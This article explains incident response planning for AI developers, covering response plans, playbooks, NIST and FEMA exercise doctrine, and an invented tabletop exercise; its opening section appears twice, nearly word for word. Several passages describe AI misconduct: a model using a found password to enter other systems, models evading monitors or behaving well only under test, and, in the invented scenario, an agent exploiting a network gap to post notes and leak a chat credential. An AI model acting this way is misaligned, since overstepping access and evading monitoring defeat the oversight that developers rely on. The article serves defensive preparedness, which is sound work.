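# Tabletop exercises and playbook design for incident response at AI developers

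## What are an AI developer's response plan, playbook and tabletop exercise?

Incident response is the work an organisation does to notice a problem with its systems, stop it from growing, repair the damage and try to learn from it. Computer security teams have done this for decades, and most of the methods proposed for AI developers come from them. An AI developer here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and operates its own most capable general-purpose models. An incident is an event in which a model, its weights or the systems around it cause harm or escape the limits set for them, or come close to doing so. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

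The main kinds of incident are these:

- Weight theft: an outsider or an employee copies a model's weights out of the company.
- Severe misuse: a customer turns a model to something like designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid.
- A model acting outside its authorisation: it takes steps that nobody allowed, for instance using a password it came across to enter another company's systems.
- A failed safeguard: a filter, monitor or sealed test environment stops working, or turns out never to have worked, whether or not anyone has exploited the gap.

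One event can easily belong under several of these headings.

This definition of an incident is wider than the usual one in computer security. The current edition of the standard American text is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It uses a definition from federal law, under which an incident either jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks or threatens to break the law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. If a paying customer with a valid login gets a model to write out a pathogen design, nobody has broken in and the service is running normally, so only the clause about use policies covers the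 case.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes an AI-specific test for what counts as an incident. Before release, the developer would write a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency.

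### Plans and playbooks

An incident response plan is the standing document in which a company records who leads the response to any incident, who may make which decisions, how to grade severity and whom to inform. For example, an AI developer's plan might allow the security lead on the night shift to take a model offline when no executive answers the phone.

A playbook is narrower than a response plan. It sets out the ordered steps and decisions for one kind of incident, or for one task within a response. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sketches a procedure that could serve as a very short playbook. It opens with a trigger, an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a defined response. Here the trigger is solid evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen.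 Staff then call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous-generation model until the developer has fixed the problem.

In practice, the plan and the playbook overlap. In another scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, the chief executive and the head of information security are both asleep, and the team lead on duty checks the playbook to learn whether to shut down a model without them. Strictly speaking, the plan should grant that authority, but it matters more that the authority is written down somewhere and that the person on duty can find it at any hour.

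Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest covering the most common types of incident and the few processes that staff may need in an emergency. Their advice doesn't settle how specific a playbook should be.

### Exercises

The vocabulary of exercises comes largely from emergency management. The US federal doctrine is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A companion FEMA training page, *Continuum of Exercises*, divides the formats into those where people talk (seminars, workshops, tabletops, games) and those where people act (drills, functional exercises, full-scale exercises). Seminars need the least preparation and full-scale exercises the most.

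In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who would respond to an incident sit together and talk through a simulated one. *What is a cyber exercise*, a teaching page from the Finnish university JAMK, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks about roles, coordination and decisions, while nobody touches any equipment. At an AI developer, the facilitator might tell the heads of security, research, legal affairs and communications that a stranger has posted a file that looks like part of the newest model's weights. Twenty minutes later, the facilitator introduces an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision. In this example, a journalist has the story and will publish within the hour. Someone must now decide whether the company will confirm it, and the group may discover that they disagree about who makes that decision.

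In a **functional exercise**, responders carry out real tasks inside a simulated incident. According to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, these exercises run in real time, controllers work from a master list of scripted events, and a "simulation cell" adds new ones, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. An AI developer could page the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. and have her revoke a set of test credentials and stop a dummy training job while colleagues phone in posing as angry customers.

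A **full-scale exercise** involves several organisations and is typically the most complex and expensive kind. A developer, its cloud provider and a government agency might rehearse withdrawing a model that hospitals use, with the hospitals actually switching to their backup systems. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* reserves the word *drill* for a supervised test of one function in one organisation, though people sometimes call a full-scale exercise a "full-scale drill". Timing how long it takes to revoke every credential that one AI agent holds would be a drill.

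After any of these exercises, as after a real incident, the organisers write an after-action report that lists what went wrong, what to correct, who is responsible for each correction and when it is due.

### The response cycle

Most descriptions of incident response follow the same order. *Preparation* is everything people do beforehand, from writing the plan to keeping an inventory of systems. *Detection* means watching for odd signals and deciding which are incidents. Because there are never enough staff, Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by scope, likely impact and urgency rather than handling them in order of arrival.

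*Containment* means stopping the incident from growing, for example by halting a run, revoking credentials or restricting access to a model. Nelson and colleagues recommend that some of these actions run automatically and that staff always be able to choose others by hand. They also suggest considering how long each measure should last, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent fix. Investigators may want to watch an intruder longer to gather evidence, but every extra hour gives the intruder a chance to reach other systems.

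*Recovery* means removing the cause, restoring service, checking that the restored systems are clean, and declaring the incident over once it meets set criteria. *Learning* means changing the plan based on what happened.

Revision 3 made learning a continuous part of incident response. Revision 2, published in 2012, described response as a loop of four phases, with lessons from the final "post-incident" phase informing the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to share lessons is too late. In their new six-function model, Govern, Identify and Protect make up preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up response. Improvement continues throughout both, and lessons are shared with whoever needs them as soon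 as they emerge.

The other large change is the document's purpose. Revision 2 was a guide to handling incidents, but NIST has since concluded that the practical details vary too much, and change too often, for one static publication to cover. Revision 3 is instead mostly a long table of desirable outcomes with priorities attached. An AI developer that wants specific steps has to write them itself or adapt them from elsewhere, such as the playbooks of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

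### What a developer can actually do

*Deployment corrections* was an early attempt to adapt this cycle to AI. O'Brien and colleagues start from the observation that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others appear later, when users find new ways to extend a model. Their framework has four stages:

1. Preparation: model the threats, set triggers, assign authority.
2. Monitoring and analysis: gather data on the model's behaviour and use, and sort real alarms from false ones.
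3. Execution: judge the severity, apply a correction, warn authorities and customers.
4. Recovery and follow-up: decide whether and how to restore the model, then review what happened.

The framework took its structure from the loop in NIST's Revision 2, and NIST replaced that loop eighteen months later. I doubt this matters much in practice, because under the framework, monitoring data should also flow back into the threat models continuously.

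## What are an AI developer's response plan, playbook and tabletop exercise?

Incident response is the work an organisation does to notice a problem with its systems, stop it from growing, repair the damage and try to learn from it. Computer security teams have done this for decades, and most of the methods proposed for AI developers come from them. An AI developer here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and operates its own most capable general-purpose models. An incident is an event in which a model, its weights or the systems around it cause harm or escape the limits set for them, or come close to doing so. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

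There are four main kinds of incident. In weight theft, an outsider or an employee copies a model's weights out of the company. In severe misuse, a customer uses a model for something like designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. In unauthorised action, a model does something nobody allowed, such as using a password it found to enter another company's systems. In safeguard failure, a filter, monitor or sealed test environment stops working, or turns out never to have worked, whether or not anyone has exploited the gap. One event can easily be several of these at once.

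This definition is wider than the usual one in computer security. The current edition of the standard American text is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It uses a definition from federal law with two parts. An incident either jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or it breaks or threatens to break the law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. If a paying customer with a valid login gets a model to write out a pathogen design, only the second part covers this case, because nobody has broken in and the service is running normally.

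*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an AI-specific test for what counts as an incident. Before release, the developer would write a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that argument, even a near miss, would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours.

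### Plans and playbooks

An incident response plan is a company's standing document for every incident. It records who leads, who may make which decisions, how to grade severity and whom to inform. For example, an AI developer's plan might allow the night-shift security lead to take a model offline if no executive answers the phone.

A playbook is narrower than a response plan. It sets out the ordered steps and decisions for one kind of incident, or for one task within a response. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sketches what could serve as a very short playbook. It opens with a trigger, an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a defined response. In this case, the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an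 emergency meeting, restrict the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers, and move all other customers to the previous-generation model until the developer has fixed the problem.

In practice the plan and the playbook overlap. In another scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, the chief executive and the head of information security are both asleep, and the team lead on duty consults the playbook before shutting a model down without them. The team lead's authority to do this strictly belongs in the plan, but it matters more that it is written down somewhere the person on duty can find it at five in the morning.

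Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest covering the most common types of incident and the few processes that staff may need in an emergency. This doesn't settle how specific a playbook should be.

### Exercises

Much of the vocabulary of exercises comes from emergency management. The US federal doctrine is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's training page *Continuum of Exercises* divides the formats into those where people talk (seminars, workshops, tabletops, games) and those where people act (drills, functional exercises, full-scale exercises). Seminars need the least preparation and full-scale exercises the most.

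In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to a real incident talk through a simulated one together. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*, a teaching page from a Finnish university, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks about roles, coordination and decisions, without anyone touching the equipment. At an AI developer, the facilitator might tell the heads of security, research, legal affairs and communications that a stranger has posted a file that looks like part of the newest model's weights. Twenty minutes later, the facilitator adds an inject, which is a new piece of information that forces a decision. In this example, a journalist has the story and will publish within the hour. Someone must now decide whether the company will confirm the story, and the group may discover that they disagree about who makes that decision.

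In a functional exercise, responders carry out real tasks in a simulated incident. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* describes these exercises as running in real time, with controllers working from a master list of scripted events, though the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. An AI developer could page the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. and have her revoke test credentials and stop a dummy training job while colleagues phone in as angry customers.

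A full-scale exercise, sometimes called a "full-scale drill", involves several organisations and is typically the most complex and expensive kind. A developer, its cloud provider and a government agency might rehearse withdrawing a model that hospitals use, with the hospitals actually switching to their backup systems. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* uses "drill" for something much smaller, a supervised activity that usually tests one function in one organisation. An example is timing how long it takes to revoke every credential that one AI agent holds.

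After any of these exercises, as after a real incident, the organisers write an after-action report that lists what went wrong, what to correct, who is responsible for each correction and when it is due.

### The response cycle

Most descriptions of incident response follow the same order. Preparation comes first and covers everything people do before an incident, from writing the plan to keeping an inventory of systems. Detection comes next and means watching for odd signals and deciding which are incidents. Because resources are limited, Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by scope, likely impact and urgency rather than handling them in order of arrival.

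Containment stops an incident from growing, for example by halting a run, revoking credentials or restricting access to a model. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some of these actions, while always letting staff choose others manually. They also suggest considering how long each measure should last, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent solution. Investigators may want to delay containment so they can watch an intruder and gather evidence, but every extra hour gives the intruder a chance to reach other systems.

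Recovery means restoring service, checking that the restored systems are clean, and declaring the incident over once it meets criteria the company set in advance. Learning means revising the plan based on what happened.

Revision 3 made learning a continuous part of incident response. Revision 2, published in 2012, described response as a cycle of four phases, with lessons drawn in a final "post-incident" phase and used in the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until the end may come too late. The new model has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect make up preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up response. Improvement runs continuously between the two, with lessons shared with whoever needs them as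 soon as they emerge.

The other large change is the document's purpose. Revision 2 was a guide to handling incidents. NIST has since concluded that the practical details vary too much, and change too often, to fit in one static publication, and Revision 3 is mostly a long table of desirable outcomes and their priorities. An AI developer that wants specific steps has to write them itself or adapt them from other sources, such as the playbooks of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

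### What a developer can actually do

*Deployment corrections* was an early attempt to fit this cycle to AI. O'Brien and colleagues start from the observation that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others appear later, when users find new ways to extend a model. Their framework has four stages:

1. Preparation: model the threats, set triggers, assign authority.
2. Monitoring and analysis: gather data on the model's behaviour and use, and sort real alarms from false ones.
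3. Execution: judge the severity, apply a correction, warn authorities and customers.
4. Recovery and follow-up: decide whether and how to restore the model, then review what happened.

The framework takes its structure from the loop in NIST's Revision 2, which NIST replaced eighteen months after the framework was published. That probably matters little, since the framework also includes feeding monitoring data back into the threat models as it comes in. A bigger limit is that it was written for models already on sale and barely covers models still in training.

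The table lists the main actions a developer can take, including two for models that no customer has used yet. O'Brien and colleagues give no timings, so the speeds are rough estimates based on what each action involves. The costs of the last two actions are also rough estimates made this way.

| Lever | What it costs | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users, or admitting only an approved list | Little for a few accounts; an approved list shuts out every other customer | Minutes, once staff know whom to block |
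| Limiting features or tools, such as web browsing or custom training | Breaks applications that rely on the feature | Minutes if the switch already exists; days or more for a new filter |
| Rolling back to an earlier model | Customers lose newer abilities; the old model may share the fault | Minutes to hours if the old model is ready to run |
| Withdrawing a model | Broken applications, lost revenue, customers who leave for competitors; in some industries, possibly lives | Access can end in minutes; the decision usually takes longer |
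| Halting training | Idle computers and a later release | Almost at once for the run itself |
| Isolating weights by cutting off the servers that hold them | Research stops, as does any service on those servers | Minutes to hours for known copies; no effect on a copy that has left |

Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, likewise counts blocking users among the fastest options and treats shutdown as a last resort. But switching off access is rarely the slow part. Microsoft took 16 hours to pull its chatbot Tay and Meta took three days to pull its model Galactica, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. In the invented case with the sleeping executives, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at 1 a.m. An automatic limit suspends most access once unsatisfactory answers pass 3%, but staff don't realize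 they are facing a hack until 5 a.m.

Automation removes some of that delay. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault in under an hour, less time than most companies need to convene a meeting. The drawback is false alarms, each of which cuts off paying customers unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers can combine the measures but need continuous logging and monitoring to support them.

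A developer can also act in advance to make withdrawing a model less damaging, by writing the right to do so into its contracts and agreeing on backup systems with customers such as emergency services. Partial measures don't always work, though. In another hypothetical case, a company considers keeping its approved customers online during an attack, but withdraws the model from everyone after realising that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack.

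### Where AI incidents differ from cyberattacks

Every example incident that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker. In an AI incident, the actor may be the model itself, working with credentials that the developer issued, so there may be no break-in to detect. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an advanced model might evade monitoring, or might recognise a test and behave well only there. That makes letting the model run a little longer to gather evidence much riskier than doing the same with an ordinary intruder. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Ortega treats this threat as more speculative than AI-assisted cyberattacks or bioweapons.

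Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the behaviour. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce harmless answers on the next hundred tries. Ortega notes that, as of 2025, no tool could reliably extract an explanation for a system's output. Much of the investigation therefore depends on what the developer was already logging when the incident began.

A faulty model can also be harder to repair than ordinary software. A software company can often correct a few lines of code and ship a patch, whereas a model may need further training, followed by tests to check that the training has not caused another problem. Even then, the fault may remain. O'Brien and colleagues observe that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. The developer may have to keep containment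 measures in place for a long time during this work. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a limit on use lasts several months.

Finally, a developer cannot recall weights that it has released or that someone has stolen. Stolen customer records can't be recalled either, but stolen weights are a working product, and whoever holds them can remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely. For openly released models, Neilon describes the developer's ability to use these levers as minimal or non-existent. O'Brien and colleagues see one partial remedy in cloud companies, which own the computers that run most large-scale AI services and might spot a harmful copy and switch it off. This would not stop a thief who owns enough hardware to run the model.

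## How does a tabletop exercise expose faults in a response plan?

Deciding what to do is usually the slow part of a response, and a tabletop exercise lets people rehearse it. People who didn't write the plan have to act on it under a time limit, using facts someone else chose. If they stop to argue about what the plan allows, that part of the plan probably needs rewriting.

Two American documents set out the standard way to test a response plan with a tabletop exercise. FEMA's *HSEEP Manual* (2020) contains the full federal exercise doctrine and applies to every kind of emergency. The programme still seems to be active, since the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requests public comment on its paperwork. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published as NIST Special Publication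 800-84, is the counterpart for computer systems. The technology it describes is dated, but its steps are still useful.

The following example is invented, including its numbers and results. An AI developer is training a model to write software. Thousands of copies of the model work as agents on programming tasks, each in a sealed environment that can reach only an internal library of software packages. Staff discover that one agent has contacted an outside service. The company has never used its response plan in a real incident, and it sets aside a morning to try the plan on this scenario.

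### Start from the decisions

In FEMA's approach, planners set the objectives of an exercise first, then choose a scenario that lets them assess those objectives. When planners instead start with a frightening story and see what people do, the discussion is interesting, but afterwards nobody can connect the notes to a particular page of the plan.

Each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's example, the staff of a fictional city must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, following a named annex of the city's emergency plan. Naming the annex is as useful as setting the time limit, because if the staff fail, planners know which part of the plan to revise.

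The planners at the fictional developer go through their plan looking for decisions that would do the most damage if they came late or went wrong. They pick four:

1. Whether to stop the training run, within 15 minutes of the first report.
2. Whether to move the response to a different communication channel, within 10 minutes of learning that the usual one is exposed.
3. Whether to revoke every agent's credentials, within 10 minutes of learning that the monitoring has failed.
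4. Whether to restart the run, within 20 minutes of someone asking.

The time limits are guesses. Ideally, a company would base them on an estimate of how fast the harm could grow, but if it has never timed its response, the first exercise at least gives it a baseline.

### Write the scenario backwards

For each decision, the planners work out what the players should and shouldn't know for the decision to be difficult. If the first inject announced that a model had escaped, everyone would agree to stop the run and the planners would learn nothing about the plan. So the first inject has to allow for an innocent explanation.

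The planners also have to decide what really happened in the scenario, because engineers will ask to see the logs and the answers must be consistent. FEMA calls this record the ground truth and lists it among the documents for exercises in which people carry out actions. A tabletop about a technical incident needs one too. In the example, an engineer left a gap in a network filter two weeks ago. An agent found the gap and has been saving notes to a public text-sharing site, where it can read them during later tasks.

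This scenario deliberately has no attacker. Scenario writers who borrow from computer security tend to include a hacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, of 169 AI incidents that the media covered between 1988 and 2021. About 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and press coverage is an uneven sample, so the share may be different now. Still, a developer that rehearses only break-ins leaves out many other kinds of incidents.

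The players see very little of this at the start. In their guide, Grance and colleagues write that a short scenario is often better than a detailed one, although people tend to assume otherwise. Participants given a long story spend their time picking it apart. The guide's sample scenario, a fire in a data centre, is one paragraph long.

Players receive all other information through injects. FEMA's format for an inject records when it arrives, who sends it to whom and how, the message, the response the planners expect and the objective it serves. FEMA designed this format for functional and full-scale exercises, but it works just as well for a tabletop. The expected response is the most useful entry because planners have to look up what the plan requires at that moment to fill it in. Sometimes they find, weeks before the exercise, that the plan requires nothing.

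Injects can be sent at set times or in response to what the players do. In *From Paper to Platform*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2024) describe software they built for student exercises at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. It can send a message after 20 minutes, when a team reaches a milestone, or when a team fails to reach one. The fictional developer's fourth decision needs an inject that depends on the players' actions, because nobody can ask to restart a run that is still going. The planners write an alternative message for a group that never stops the run.

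Planners also prepare for the players to miss something. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) points out that part of a planned discussion may never happen because nobody asks the right question. If nobody orders a sweep of the network, for instance, nobody finds the attacker's second way in. FEMA's remedy is a contingency inject, which the facilitator holds back and uses only if the players have not done what the planners expected. In the example exercise, this is an email from the text-sharing site's abuse team, ready in case nobody asks what the agent has been posting. An evaluator should write down the omission before the facilitator sends the email, because in a real incident it might never come.

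Finally, the planners test the full exercise on colleagues who won't be playing in the real session. Švábenský and colleagues did this before each of their three sessions, to check that a team could meaningfully complete the exercise and to fix errors.

### Who sits where

The players are the people who have a job in the plan. Hays and White list the usual ones for a security exercise: an incident commander, engineers, communications staff, a lawyer, someone from human resources, someone from the helpdesk, and a senior leader who can make expensive decisions. An AI developer would add the people who run training and monitoring, and probably a researcher who knows the model well.

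Grance and colleagues recommend that senior and operational staff hold separate exercises first, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint one to check that they can work together. The fictional company has completed the separate exercises and is now holding the joint one with the on-call engineer, the security lead, the head of training, the head of monitoring, a lawyer, a press officer and the chief operating officer.

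The facilitator answers questions from the ground truth and brings the discussion back when it wanders. The evaluators take notes without speaking. FEMA wants them to have expertise in the area they observe, and gives each of them a guide listing the tasks and targets to look for. Grance and colleagues use a single "data collector", who works from criteria the planners wrote beforehand.

Choosing a role for the plan's author is hard. Grance and colleagues want the facilitator to know the plan thoroughly, which makes the author an obvious candidate. But an author tends to fill gaps in the plan from memory ("what we meant there was..."), and she may not be available to do so during a real incident at 2 a.m. The fictional company therefore makes her an evaluator and asks her to keep quiet during the exercise.

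FEMA also says that players should be told they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, and that evaluators should record what happened without attributing it to individuals. These rules matter a good deal at a company full of ambitious people, where an engineer who isn't sure how to stop a training run will only admit it if doing so has no consequences for her.

FEMA also wants every document and message clearly marked as part of an exercise. At an AI developer, an unmarked screenshot about an agent escaping its test environment could easily reach the wrong chat channel, and from there a journalist.

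### The morning itself

The invented exercise follows the sample agenda in Grance and colleagues' guide: 45 minutes for introductions and a briefing, 105 minutes for discussion and 30 minutes for the debrief. In the scenario, it is 2:10 on a Saturday morning and the head of training is on a long flight. He is sitting at the table, but the facilitator has told him he may not speak.

| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces | Time taken (target) | Gap |
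|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A network log shows 41 uploads in six hours from one training machine to a public text-sharing site. The monitoring dashboard shows nothing unusual. | Stop the run, or let it continue while staff investigate | 38 minutes (15) | Only the head of training may stop a run, and the plan names no deputy |
| 40 | One of the uploads contains a working password for an account that can read the company's chat system, including the channel the responders are using. | Move to another channel | 22 minutes (10) | The backup is a conference line, but its number is on an internal page behind the same login as the chat |
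| 65 | The head of monitoring finds that the tool has been skipping every agent session longer than an hour. | Revoke all the agents' credentials, or only those on the one machine | 9 minutes (10) | Revoking credentials deletes the session records, and nobody copied them first |
| 80 | The chief operating officer says a partner expects the model on Monday. She wants to block the text-sharing site and restart. | Who may restart the run, and on what evidence | No decision after 25 minutes (20) | The plan has no rule for restarting a run |

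In the first row, which is the most instructive, the on-call engineer said four minutes in that she would stop the run. The security lead looked up clause 4.2 and told her that she couldn't. Two people then named the same deputy for the head of training, a third named someone else, and somebody suggested waking the chief executive. Better monitoring would not have helped, because the group spent 34 of its 38 minutes on who had the authority to stop the run and almost none on the evidence.

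In the third row, the group met its target by deciding quickly, but it destroyed the best evidence of what the agents had been doing. Evaluators need to record more than times, because one who tracked only speed would have marked this as the morning's one success.

### Making it hard enough

Competent people can talk their way through an easy scenario without opening the plan. Hays and White argue that an exercise succeeds whether the group performs well or badly, because a good performance confirms that the right tools and skills are in place, but this is true only if the group could have failed.

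Ambiguous evidence is the most important difficulty to build into an exercise. The 41 uploads, for example, might have come from a software package that sends crash reports to its makers. The players then have to decide how much suspicion is enough to stop a run, which many plans don't specify. The planners should not resolve the ambiguity early when the group gets stuck.

The easiest complication to arrange is an absent decision-maker. Grance and colleagues' sample questions include one about how the response would proceed if a fire had injured critical staff. Asking the decision-maker to attend but stay silent works better than not inviting them, because the other participants keep turning to them and the evaluators can count how often.

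In an emergency, people use the company chat out of habit because they are already on it. An exercise can test this habit by including a compromised channel. Hays and White mention that a facilitator may record whether responders kept talking on one. This matters more for an AI developer than for most companies, since the agent under investigation may have an account on the same system.

Commercial pressure is difficult to simulate realistically. The security lead will easily refuse a junior colleague reading the chief operating officer's lines, but he may find it harder to refuse the actual chief operating officer, who knows what the delay would cost and has some influence over his next promotion. She should therefore play herself, and the planners should give her a reasonable case. In the example, she can correctly argue that blocking a single site would stop the uploads that staff know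 about.

A tabletop exercise can also test whether players question what the monitoring tool reports. In an ordinary tabletop, whatever the facilitator says is true, so players learn to treat every statement as a fact. At an AI developer, most of the evidence comes through software that watches the model, and O'Brien and colleagues have warned that an advanced model might evade it. The facilitator should therefore report what the dashboard shows rather than what the agents are doing, and leave the players to notice the difference. The exercise must still be fair, so a player who asks how long the monitor follows each session should get a correct answer.

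Planners can make an exercise too difficult. FEMA asks for scenarios that are plausible and realistic as well as challenging, and Grance and colleagues warn planners of functional exercises against sending so many injects that they overwhelm participants. If the planners put all five difficulties into the first ten minutes, the group will fail and nobody will know which clause of the plan was at fault. The example introduces the difficulties mostly one at a time, though its first inject probably includes one too many.

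### From the debrief to a corrected plan

The debrief, which emergency planners call a hotwash, starts while everyone is still in the room. Grance and colleagues recommend that the facilitator ask participants where they felt they did well, where they need more training, and which parts of the plan need updating. FEMA adds a separate meeting for the facilitators and evaluators, who have seen things the players missed.

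The analysis comes later and takes longer. FEMA's evaluators compare what the players did with what the plan required. They first reconstruct the sequence of events and only then look for causes, tracing each one back to the one behind it. At the fictional company, the run continued for 38 minutes because the engineer lacked authority to stop it. She lacked authority because clause 4.2 dates from a time when agents had no network access and the worst outcome of a bad run was wasted computing. The clause stayed in the plan because nobody reviews the plan when the training methods change. That last cause is worth finding because it has probably left other clauses out of date too.

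The participants agree on the corrections for the after-action report at a follow-up meeting. Corrections vary a lot in quality. FEMA's example of a correction is a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills in its fictional city. A seminar helps the people who attend, but some of them will leave and their replacements will be just as confused, so it is better to change the plan when the fault lies there.

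Clause 4.2 originally read:

> The Head of Training decides whether to stop a training run.

The new version reads:

> If an agent contacts any system outside its permitted list, the on-call engineer stops the run immediately, without needing approval. The engineer then pages the Head of Training and the security lead. If neither answers within ten minutes, the engineer pages the next person on the duty list. The company will not penalise an engineer for stopping a run that turns out to have been safe.

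This will cause some needless stops, but the company can bear those much more easily than needlessly withdrawing a model that customers depend on. The clause includes the final sentence because an engineer who expects to get in trouble for a false alarm will look for someone to ask, even if the rest of the clause allows acting without approval.

The plan has three other corrections. Everyone on the duty list now carries the conference number on a printed card. Staff copy session records before revoking credentials if they can do it within two minutes. Otherwise, they revoke the credentials without waiting for the copy. A run restarts only when the security lead and the head of training have both confirmed in writing that staff have found the cause, fixed it and checked the fix. The chief operating officer can ask for a restart but has no vote on it.

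A good after-action report can be short, and it should not rely on whether participants enjoyed the exercise. The sample report in Grance and colleagues' guide gives about as much space to participants' opinions of the event as to its findings. Those opinions help with planning the next session, but they are weak evidence about the plan, because a group can enjoy an exercise without finding any faults.

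FEMA wants organisations to track corrections until they are complete, and then to check that they work. Checking a single clause can be quick. Three weeks later, the fictional company repeats the first inject with a different engineer on call and a different story, so that nobody can rely on remembering the answer. This time the engineer says she would stop the run after six minutes, but she also mentions that she has never typed the command.

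### What a tabletop cannot test

When a player in a tabletop exercise says she is stopping the run, the facilitator can only say that it has stopped. In a real incident, the player might not have permission to use the command, the command might fail halfway, or the software that restarts crashed jobs might start the run again. The discussion would go the same way in every case, so the exercise would not expose these faults.

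Grance and colleagues divide the remaining work between two other formats. A functional exercise can reveal whether an engineer who has just woken up can find the right command, log in and use it correctly. A test, in their vocabulary, checks the equipment itself against a measurable standard, for example by cutting the power to a system to see whether the backup takes over. A developer needs to know both whether its shutdown command works, which is strictly a matter for a test, and whether its staff can use the command in time, which is a matter for a functional exercise. It can find out both on the same night by paging the engineer and having her stop a real but unimportant job.

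Stopping an unimportant job leaves some doubt about whether an important one would stop, because a small job on a few machines may stop cleanly when a large one spread over thousands does not. Grance and colleagues accept that organisations sometimes test copies of their systems, since testing the real ones can disrupt the business, but the only way to be sure about the large job is to stop it. A developer can do this just after the run has saved its progress, when little work would be lost. Grance and colleagues also recommend having someone ready who can call the test off.

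The times from a tabletop are also useful for showing where the group got stuck and for comparison with the next attempt, but they don't predict how long the company would take in a real incident. The players are awake, in one room, with the plan in front of them. The 38 minutes in the example include no time for unanswered pages, lost passwords or getting out of bed, though they do include some polite conversation that people would cut short in a real emergency.

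Tabletop exercises about AI agents have a further limit, because the facilitator has to guess how the agent would react when staff begin cutting off its access. Planners of a flood exercise, by contrast, have a fair idea of how water behaves. A functional exercise can reduce the guesswork by putting a real agent in the test environment, though the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

Functional exercises take more effort. Planning starts at least a few months ahead, and the exercise itself can last from several hours to several days. Grance and colleagues recommend holding training and tabletops first, so that people arrive knowing their roles. FEMA generally suggests a discussion for reviewing a new plan or policy, and an exercise in which people act for testing whether responders can carry it out. At the fictional company, the first clause is now ready for people to act out, but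 the restart rule isn't, because nobody has talked it through yet.

### Shorter formats

A full tabletop is hard to arrange. Grance and colleagues allow at least a month to plan a simple one and three months for a complex one. Hays and White say that an outside firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 and that many companies hold exercises once or twice a year at most. A large AI developer can easily afford the fee, but may find it nearly impossible to get the heads of training, security and legal affairs into one room for a morning.

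In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play, "When AI goes HAIWIRE", has players make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In the scenario that Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, just as officials are relying on it to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. The incident is well chosen because somebody has to decide whether to keep trusting the tool even though there has been no attack and the software is running normally.

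The exercise fits with Brennen's broader advice that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. It can take weeks to understand why a system went wrong, and the plan describes what to do with it in the meantime. An hour is enough to discover that no such plan exists, or that several people each believe they are in charge. Brennen reports no results from the sessions, and because the system is fictional, the players are mostly testing their instincts. To find faults in its own plan, a developer would have to use that plan in the exercise and replace the fictional system with one of its own models.

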